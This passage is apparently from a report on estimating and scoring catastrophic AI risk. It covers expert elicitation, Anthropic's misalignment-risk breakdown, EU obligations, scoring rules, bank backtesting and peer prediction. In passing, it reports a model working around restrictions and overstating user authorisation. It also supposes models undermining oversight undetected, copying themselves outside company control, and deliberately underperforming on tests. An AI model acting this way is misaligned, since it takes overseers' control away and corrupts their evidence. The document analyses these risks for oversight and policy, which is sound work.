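6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the total harm.

Because there is little data on harm from AI, Murray and colleagues use expert judgments, which they collect through a structured method called the IDEA protocol. Each expert first privately gives a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then sees the others' anonymous answers and discusses the reasons for the differences. Everyone then revises their estimates in private, and the organisers average the results. Discussion brings out facts that only one person knew, and private answers make it harder for a senior or confident person to sway the group. The researchers also tried language models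 as extra estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts.

Invented figures for a ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, show how the calculation works:

| Input, without AI | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 25 to 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 0.5% to 8% |
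| Average damage per success | $5 million | $1 million to $25 million |

The 2% comes from multiplying the probabilities of four stages: getting into the network (10%), spreading through it (50%), locking the files before anyone notices (80%), and causing losses that backups cannot undo (50%). Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages.

Multiplying the central estimates gives $100 million a year. To find the range, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, 90% of the results fall between about $10 million and $1 billion. The average is higher than the central estimate, at about $275 million, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. The chance of more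 than $1 billion in damage is about 5%.

Suppose the experts think a model with a certain test score would double the number of attempts and raise the chance of getting into a network from 10% to 15%. The central estimate triples to $300 million, and the chance of exceeding $1 billion rises to about 20%. The stages also show where AI help matters most. If AI made it certain that criminals could lock the files unnoticed, the overall chance of success would rise only from 2% to 2.5%, so a developer would do better to test the model's skill at breaking in.

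Assuming the inputs are independent has a large effect on the estimate. If the same conditions that produce many attackers also make attacks more successful and more damaging, high values tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where all four inputs rise and fall together, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage without AI is about 19% instead of 5%. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which assumption the analysts made.

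Cybercrime suits this method because companies, insurers and police can count attacks and losses. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses barely change, analysts can easily review the model. They also intend the method for biological weapons and loss of control over AI, where nearly every input would be an expert's judgment. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least provides an upper bound on the baseline. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

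### How Anthropic divides up misalignment risk

Anthropic used a similar breakdown for misalignment in its August 2026 report, but with words in place of numbers. It started from the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It set aside misalignment that someone had engineered on purpose, and harm by any route other than the eight it had listed, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It divided the rest into three kinds, and split each into the chance that it occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The claims that thezvi quotes from the report give these ratings:

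| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The evidence is best for known misalignment, because Anthropic can observe it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports cases in which the model worked around restrictions or overstated what a user had authorised while trying to finish the user's task. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. That frequency is measured, but concluding that the expected harm is "low" still requires judgment about what such behaviour could lead to.

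The evidence against severe misalignment across many situations is indirect. Anthropic had not seen it in earlier models trained in similar ways, and when researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the results were easy to spot. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations produces less evidence, and Anthropic was less confident that it was absent. thezvi thought the conclusion was probably true but that the argument for it relied mostly on the company's experience.

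Anthropic relied most on judgment in deciding what to set aside. The company believes that its eight routes cover the danger well enough and that engineered misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. thezvi objected that a developer's success against eight threats it had prepared for is poor evidence about a threat it had not thought of. Several of the other ratings also share the assumption that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. If that assumption is wrong, several factors are too low at once, as when the inputs to the ransomware model rise together.

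Verbal ratings such as "low" also can't be multiplied unless they are given numerical values. For known misalignment, suppose the chance of occurrence is close to 100% and harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. If "low" means one in ten, multiplying low harm by a low unprevented share gives 1 in 100. If "low" means one in a hundred, the result is 1 in 10,000.

Verbal ratings are also hard to add. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", but it rated the risk from engineered misalignment, one part of that total, as "low". thezvi pointed out that the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely for that part, and numbers would have let readers check whether the two ratings were consistent.

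### What European law asks developers to estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms arising from what those models can do. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that offers one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories must model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. They may express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without giving a probability.

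Signatories divide each risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and must also forecast when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must include the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic, for example, places Mythos 5.1 in the first of its two cyber tiers, for models that give meaningful technical help but still need people to carry out large operations. A model in the second tier could run such operations entirely by itself and develop new methods of attack. If Anthropic forecast a 30% chance of reaching that tier by June 2027, the outcome would be known within months. But Anthropic itself would decide whether its model had reached the tier. Signatories send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, and must publish a summary only if that is necessary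 to assess or reduce the risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

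The Commission would have trouble showing that an estimate was wrong, because the Act defines risk only as a "combination" of a harm's probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. The paper studied how the Act sorts AI systems into risk classes, but the Act's definition of risk also applies to general-purpose models.

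A risk estimate must state what its probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities about a similar forecast. New York was the only city where most people gave the meteorologists' meaning, which is that it rains on that share of days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for that share of the day, or over that share of the region. An AI developer has even more choice about what to report, because a harm that is very unlikely in any one conversation can still happen daily in a heavily used service. Both descriptions are accurate, so the developer can report whichever sounds safer.

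The word "combination" is also ambiguous. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of killing ten people and another has a 1 in a million chance of killing a million. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, the two systems are equally risky, with one expected death each. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies looking at severity first, which would put the second system in a higher class. They warn that if developers may choose the method, some will engage in "risk hacking" by choosing definitions and measurements that put their systems in a lower class.

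### The dispute over numbers

The most fundamental objection to numerical risk estimates is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicine, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often a new drug causes it. Many harms from advanced AI have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them. A probability has little meaning if analysts cannot describe the events it covers, and a developer who gives a figure such as 0.03% would then be implying knowledge it does not have.

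A developer can also adjust the inputs to a numerical estimate to get the result it wants. Suppose a regulator would allow the ransomware model only if the chance of more than $1 billion in damage were at most 5%, and the calculation gives 5.3%. Lowering the central estimate for a successful attack from 2% to 1.9% brings the result down to 4.9%, and no expert could say which of the two inputs is right.

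Murray and colleagues reply that a prediction phrased with a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove false, so it does little to improve later predictions. Numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may never discover that one means 1% and the other 1 in 100,000. If they fill in the same model, they can see which input they disagree on.

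Developers can also tune risk estimates stated in words, and this is harder to detect than tuning numbers. thezvi expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. If the developer has published a calculation, an auditor can at least rerun it with 2% in place of 1.9% and ask why the developer changed the figure.

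Developers can avoid much of the worry about false precision by stating risks in broad bands. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, places each risk in one band for likelihood and another for impact. For AI catastrophes, each likelihood band could cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. "Very low" would then refer to a specific band, and a forecaster could be graded on it. Bands do not account for events nobody has imagined, so a developer would still need to give a separate allowance for harms outside its scenarios and explain how it chose that allowance.

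Carpenter and colleagues also want to keep numerical estimates. They propose that one group describe possible disasters in detail and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat the exercise to describe and price more harms that nobody had previously imagined. Because the groups are separate, the people who write a frightening scenario do not also decide how likely it is. A developer that wrote its own scenarios and set its own probabilities would lack that check.

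## Scoring the near-term forecasts that a safety claim implies

Once a developer states a risk as a number, other people can grade that number against what happens. Forecasters mostly use two formulas to do this. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both. A forecaster who reports 10% for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3.

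Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. For the log score, the expected penalty falls as r rises towards p and grows as r rises past it, so the best report is again p.

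Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If a regulator scored developers on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a developer that believed a risk was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero. Under that rule, developers would minimize their expected penalty by reporting zero for any risk they believed was below 50%.

### Why scoring the main claim directly fails

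A regulator still learns almost nothing about very small probabilities from proper scoring rules. The table gives the scores of two developers that forecast the same catastrophe.

| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

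If no catastrophe occurs, the two forecasts' Brier scores differ by about one millionth, and the lower forecast scores better whether or not it was better founded. Even if a catastrophe occurs, their scores differ only slightly.

Suppose a regulator charged $1 million per penalty point. A developer that believed the risk of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 but reported 1 in 10,000 would expect the lie to cost it 81 cents under the Brier score and about $1,400 under the log score. The log score average is misleading because the developer would save $900 in the 99.9% of cases without a catastrophe and owe an extra $2.3 million in the rest, when it might no longer exist to pay.

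### Forecasting nearer events

Under interim scoring, a developer whose main safety claim cannot be tested soon files forecasts of nearer events on which that claim depends. If it argues that its models lack a dangerous ability, it can forecast when a model will first pass a stated test of that ability. If it relies on safeguards, it can forecast how often hired attackers will get past them. If it claims that its models rarely act against instructions, it can forecast the number of serious incidents in the next six months. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already forecast when they will reach the next capability tier, so a regulator could begin by scoring those forecasts.

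Nearer events provide evidence much faster because they are more common. Suppose a developer gives each of a set of possible incidents a 5% chance and a critic gives each 15%. The difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the incidents are independent and the critic is right, the results of about 43 forecasts will on average favour the critic by 20 to 1. If the developer is right, it takes about 59 to favour the developer as strongly. A developer could resolve that many in a year or two, whereas it can take decades without a catastrophe to distinguish between two estimates of catastrophic risk.

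These scores are relevant to the main claim only if the developer also says how each outcome would change its estimate. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2031 at 1 in 10,000. It also gives a 10% chance that a model will copy itself outside the company's control this year, and says that the catastrophe risk would then be 1 in 2,000. Because the overall risk has to be the weighted average of the two cases, the risk if no model copies itself must be about 1 in 18,000. If a model does copy itself, the developer has committed in advance to raising its published estimate fivefold, and would have to explain in public if it no longer accepted the higher figure.

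Nobody can score the conditional estimates, because they concern the same unobserved catastrophe as the safety claim. A developer could forecast incidents perfectly and still greatly underestimate the danger they indicate. Outsiders can only check that the estimates are consistent and compare them with other people's.

### Choosing questions that matter

The developer and its critics need to agree on which nearer events are informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewee then named an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly change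 this estimate, and did the same for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram showing how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome.

A team of question writers turned the events into 75 questions with exact conditions for a yes or no. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the extinction risk after either answer. From these figures the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is the improvement in log score on the main question that a person expects from learning the answer. If U is the catastrophe and c the nearer event,

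VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the penalty that someone who believes q would expect for reporting p. Dividing the VOI by the expected gain from learning whether U itself will happen gives a percentage of the maximum.

In the example of the self-copying model, the question's value is about 5% of the maximum. A question about an event with a 50% chance of happening would be easier to score, but if the event would raise the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000, the question's value would be only about 0.2% of the maximum.

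The most informative question in the study, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The second, at 3.6%, was whether an AI system in some country would shut many people out of their rights or assets by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The most informative of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

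These figures come from eight people's quick guesses about remote events. They also measure what people expect to learn, and McCaslin and colleagues want to check from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Even the best question would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty. Some of the informative questions could also take a long time to resolve. One, on whether developers will have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, has a deadline of 2050.

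Superforecasters, who mostly thought the risk small, found questions about concrete harms most informative. The experts, who were more worried, gave more weight to questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning their systems. A developer and its critics would probably divide in a similar way, so McCaslin and colleagues' second measure, which estimates how much a question's answer would reduce the disagreement between two named people, may suit regulators better. A regulator could collect conditional estimates from the developer and a critic, then require forecasts on the questions with the highest scores. The public can already try the exercise on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the study's indicators.

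### What banks' regulators learned from scoring common losses

Bank regulators have the longest experience of assessing a rare risk through a more common one. They want banks to hold enough capital to survive large trading losses, which are too rare to provide a useful count. In 1996 they let banks calculate the capital requirement with their own risk models, provided the banks backtested the models by comparing past predictions with actual results. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the test.

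Each day the bank forecasts its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, where the multiplier that sets its required capital stays at 3. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the regulator normally raises the multiplier to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically.

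The capital requirement used losses over ten days, but the Committee tested one-day forecasts because a bank's holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. This made the test somewhat less relevant to the requirement.

The number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution if the days are independent. The chance of exactly k exceptions from an accurate model is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Summing over the values of k in each zone, for an accurate model and for models that understate losses, gives the following chances.

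| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate bank therefore has about an 11% chance of a false alarm each year, and a 68% chance of at least one over ten separate years. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still gets a green result 44% of the time. No single cut-off avoids both errors, so the Committee used three zones and put the burden of proof on banks in the middle zone. AI regulators would face the same trade-off with less data, since few developers will have 250 comparable results a year.

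The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that the test could miss clusters of exceptions. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily figures from five large US banks. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, because their forecasts of loss were about twice as large as they needed to be. During the crisis, losses exceeded the forecasts on between 2.7% and 10% of days. Nearly all the exceptions therefore came when the banks most needed accurate forecasts. A regulator who looked only at the total would have found little wrong, because the rate over the whole period was statistically consistent with 1% for four of the five banks. The banks' models typically relied on about three years of market history and adjusted too slowly.

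*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions in one quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. If its model had been accurate and its days independent, the chance of eight years without an exception would have been about 1 in 500 million. The forecasts were plainly not calibrated, but the zones penalise a bank only for having too many exceptions, so UBS stayed in the green zone during those years. A proper score would also have penalised forecasts that produced too few. Part of the reason for the low count is harmless, since banks at the time often counted fees as trading income, which hid some losses.

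*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that UBS ended 2007 with 29 exceptions. UBS also lost $19 billion that year on mortgage securities. Its model had treated the top-rated securities like top-rated corporate bonds, and the price history behind the ratings covered only a period of rising house prices. Value at risk does not indicate how large a loss beyond the limit will be, so a bank could have the right number of exceptions and still be ruined by one of them. By April 2008, UBS had written off $37.4 billion in nine months, according to *UBS will write down $19 billion* (AP, 2008).

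Banks also published claims about much rarer losses. Deutsche Bank said that at the end of 2007 it needed €13,611 million of capital to cover its losses in all but the worst 1 year in 5,000. AI developers would have to state similarly small probabilities, and no bank has thousands of comparable years to test such a claim against. Jorion thought the true figure was uncertain by several billion euros.

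Researchers disagree about whether exceptions gave useful warning. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that the crisis showed exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail. Jorion points out that UBS and the investment bank Bear Stearns had the most exceptions in their groups in 2007 and the most devastating losses, although by then they already held the bad securities. Goldman Sachs acted sooner, investigating and cutting its exposure after its mortgage desk lost more than its forecast several days in a row in December 2006. The test worked best there as a prompt to look at one desk, well before the annual count of exceptions could have moved the bank into another zone.

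Regulators have kept the method and tightened it. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, the multiplier runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use its own model to set capital. If the bank cannot calculate the forecast or the result for a day, that day counts as an exception.

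For AI, the nearest equivalent of a one-day loss is ordinary misuse or a minor unauthorised action. A developer that forecasts these well shows that it understands its models under present conditions. A more capable model, or one with new tools, can change those conditions, as falling house prices did for banks. The accuracy of forecasts about the months just after a release would therefore be more revealing than average accuracy over a quiet year.

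### Whether good short-run forecasters are right about catastrophe

If people who forecast well over three years also tended to agree about extinction, regulators would have a reason to trust their long-run view. In the best test so far, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

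Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

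On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% would have a log score of 3.8, and a forecast of 8.6% would have a log score of 2.5. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

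The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic and existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of forecasters did not differ noticeably in their views about extinction caused by AI.

This result counts against inferring that a developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is probably right because it predicted its incident numbers accurately. It is weaker evidence against interim scoring in general, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and many of them were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Most had nothing to do with AI, and nobody had selected them for how much their answers would change estimates of extinction risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

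The tournament graded people on general forecasting skill, but a regulator would also use a developer's filings to check the assumptions of a particular argument. If a safety case assumes that a model will not pass a certain test within a year, and the model passes in three months, that part of the case has failed, whatever the developer's average score. A safety case built in 2022 on the superforecasters' view of mathematics would have overestimated how long AI would lag behind the best young mathematicians. Inaccurate interim forecasts can therefore damage a safety claim more than accurate ones can support it.

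The simple formulas also give regulators a minimum standard. A developer with private test results and advance knowledge of its own training plans should forecast more accurately than a trend line. If it can't, its judgment about less familiar events probably deserves little trust.

### How a developer could get a good score without good forecasts

A developer can get an excellent Brier score by forecasting only easy questions, for example by giving a 1% chance to each of a hundred things that almost never happen. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster who wants to protect an average Brier score of 0.09 should avoid every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. An event with a known 30% chance gives an expected score of 0.21, which makes the average worse. But regulators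 often need forecasts most for uncertain events.

Scoring a developer's forecasts against a trend line, or against outsiders' forecasts on the same questions, removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions. But if forecasters are rewarded for the sum of their small improvements over the average competitor, they score better by copying the crowd's forecast than by leaving a question blank. A regulator should therefore collect the developer's forecasts before publishing anyone else's.

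Selective filing is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 40 events and eight of them happen, twice as many as it predicted. If it publishes only 20 of the forecasts, including two for events that happened, it appears perfectly calibrated. Sempere and Lawsen suggest making forecasters answer every question, or filling each gap with the crowd's median. The bank rule is harsher, because a missing result counts against the bank. For AI, outsiders would need to choose the questions and keep dated copies of the answers. Even then, a forecaster can pass some calibration tests without knowing anything about the subject.

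A scoring rule can also stop being proper when questions close early. Sempere and Lawsen found this fault in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, which averages a person's daily Brier scores over the time a question is open. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week. If it does not happen then, it will not happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports r for two weeks and can safely switch to zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it does not, they are only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

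0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.74. The best report is 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. The cure is to give the two weeks the same weight in both cases, which makes 10% the best report again. According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment already knew of the problem and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but other participants voted against correcting it.

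Questions about AI incidents would often close early, because a question like "Will this happen by December?" is settled as soon as the incident occurs. The faulty rule then encourages forecasters to overstate the risk. It encourages them to understate the risk if a developer can get a question cancelled. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of happening, but half the time that it would have happened, the developer withdraws the model first and the regulator drops the question. The incident then happens in only about 5% of the questions that are scored, so a forecast of 5% scores best. Withdrawing a dangerous model is right, and the regulator could avoid rewarding a misleading forecast by also asking in advance whether the model will be withdrawn.

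Prizes also distort forecasts. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities entered a five-question contest against 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating the uncertainty on two questions. A regulator that offered lighter supervision to the best-scoring developer would create the same incentive to misstate uncertainty.

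The money that depends on the score may also be small compared with what the developer could gain by misreporting. At $1 million per Brier point, a developer that believes a risk is 20% expects to lose $22,500 by filing 5% instead. If the lower figure brings forward a release worth $10 million, the developer will file it. Developers can also influence the results they forecast. A company that has predicted three incidents can keep the count at three by investigating less, so an outside body would have to do at least some of the counting.

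## Scoring without outcomes, and how a test can be passed without knowledge

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if somebody sees the outcome and can still pay the reward. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises a bonus at the end of the quarter for an accurate answer. The employee can collect the bonus only if the firm survives, so the best answer is zero, whatever the true risk. A developer that expected to be rewarded for accuracy only if no catastrophe occurred would have the same incentive to report zero risk.

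Economists and psychologists have looked for ways to pay people for honest estimates without using the outcome. Their methods grade each person's answer by comparing it with other people's answers.

### Grading forecasters against each other

The simplest method pays people when their answers match. It was first used in a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to match by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Paying for matches therefore encourages people to report what everybody knows rather than what only they know.

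*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcomes. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and reason well, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

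The method depends on that expectation. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers all match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three give it, because nobody gains by changing alone. If they all know that one of them will always do the modelling, and expect anyone who models to reach the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

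In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. Two groups competed for $100 prizes, one by forecasting the outcomes and the other by predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. The third group entered a prize draw in which accuracy made no difference. The researchers measured errors on a scale where the third group's average was zero and lower numbers were better.

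| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Graded on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Graded on the panel's answers | 428 | −0.52 |
| Not graded | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The two graded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the ungraded group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range and not just their central estimate, people graded on outcomes did slightly better than people graded on the panel's answers.

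Lehmann points out that this experiment did not test the full method, because the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, which would make predicting its answers much the same task as predicting the outcome. People have less reason to assume this about a panel's views on human extinction.

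The second experiment did use two teams, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The word "immediately" matters because governments tend to order people to wear masks when many are dying. A forecaster asked for the death toll "if there is a mask mandate" might therefore give a higher figure even if they thought masks saved lives.

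The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved. They expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders.

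The forecasters did worse on the death totals. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months. Independent teams can evidently agree about which policies work best and still share a large underestimate of the danger.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for existential risks, in which each panel of forecasters is scored on how well it predicts another panel's median forecast. An AI regulator could ask two panels how much a proposed safeguard would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and give their estimates more weight if they agreed. But if both panels relied on the same reassuring public reports, they could predict each other's medians well and get full marks even though their estimates were wrong. Friends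 on opposite panels could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the panels anonymous and using more than two of them.

Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who uses evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such evidence rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This reply does not apply to a developer's unpublished tests, which outsiders have no chance of finding. Suppose those tests persuade the developer that a risk is 1 in 100, but it expects an outside panel to say 1 in 10,000. If the penalty is the squared difference in powers of ten, the developer would expect to lose four points by reporting 1 in 100 and none by reporting 1 in 10,000. The regulator could fix this by showing the panel the same tests,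 if it had the power to obtain them.

### Correcting for unreliable peers

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that grade people's reports using only other people's reports. Some newer methods try to correct for mistakes in those other reports. Surrogate scoring, for example, treats a peer's answer as an unreliable indicator of the truth and adjusts the score for how often such answers are wrong.

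Suppose a developer gives a 30% chance that one of its models deliberately underperformed on a past test. Nobody will ever know for certain, but an outside reviewer studies the records and says yes or no. Reviewers miss 20% of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the truth were known, the developer's Brier score would be 0.49 for yes and 0.09 for no. The surrogate scores are

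(0.9 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.604 if the reviewer says yes, and

(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.7 = 0.033 if the reviewer says no,

where 0.7 is 1 minus the two error rates. If the model did underperform, the reviewer says yes 80% of the time, and the developer's average score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49. If it did not, the average is 0.09. On average the developer gets the score that the truth would have given it, so it still does best to report what it believes.

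The method requires knowing the reviewers' error rates, which analysts can estimate from how often reviewers agree across many similar questions, as long as the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If one model fools all the reviewers in the same way, their agreement makes them look reliable. The method also works better for hidden facts than for future events, because no reviewer can observe, even unreliably, whether a catastrophe will happen in 2031.

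Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used surrogate scoring and four other peer methods to look for the best forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged the answers of the people with the highest peer scores, usually the top tenth. These averages were consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice of peer method made no significant difference. A regulator could use peer scores to choose a panel before any outcomes were known. The panel's skill might not extend to catastrophes, though, since forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to their views on extinction.

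Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is still too thin to recommend them for policy or business. Many are so complicated that respondents cannot see how their answers affect their pay, which defeats the purpose of the incentive.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

When outcomes arrive, a regulator can compare them with a developer's forecasts, but a good score may not mean that the developer knows anything. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be sure of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), journals rejected the paper several times because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to publish.

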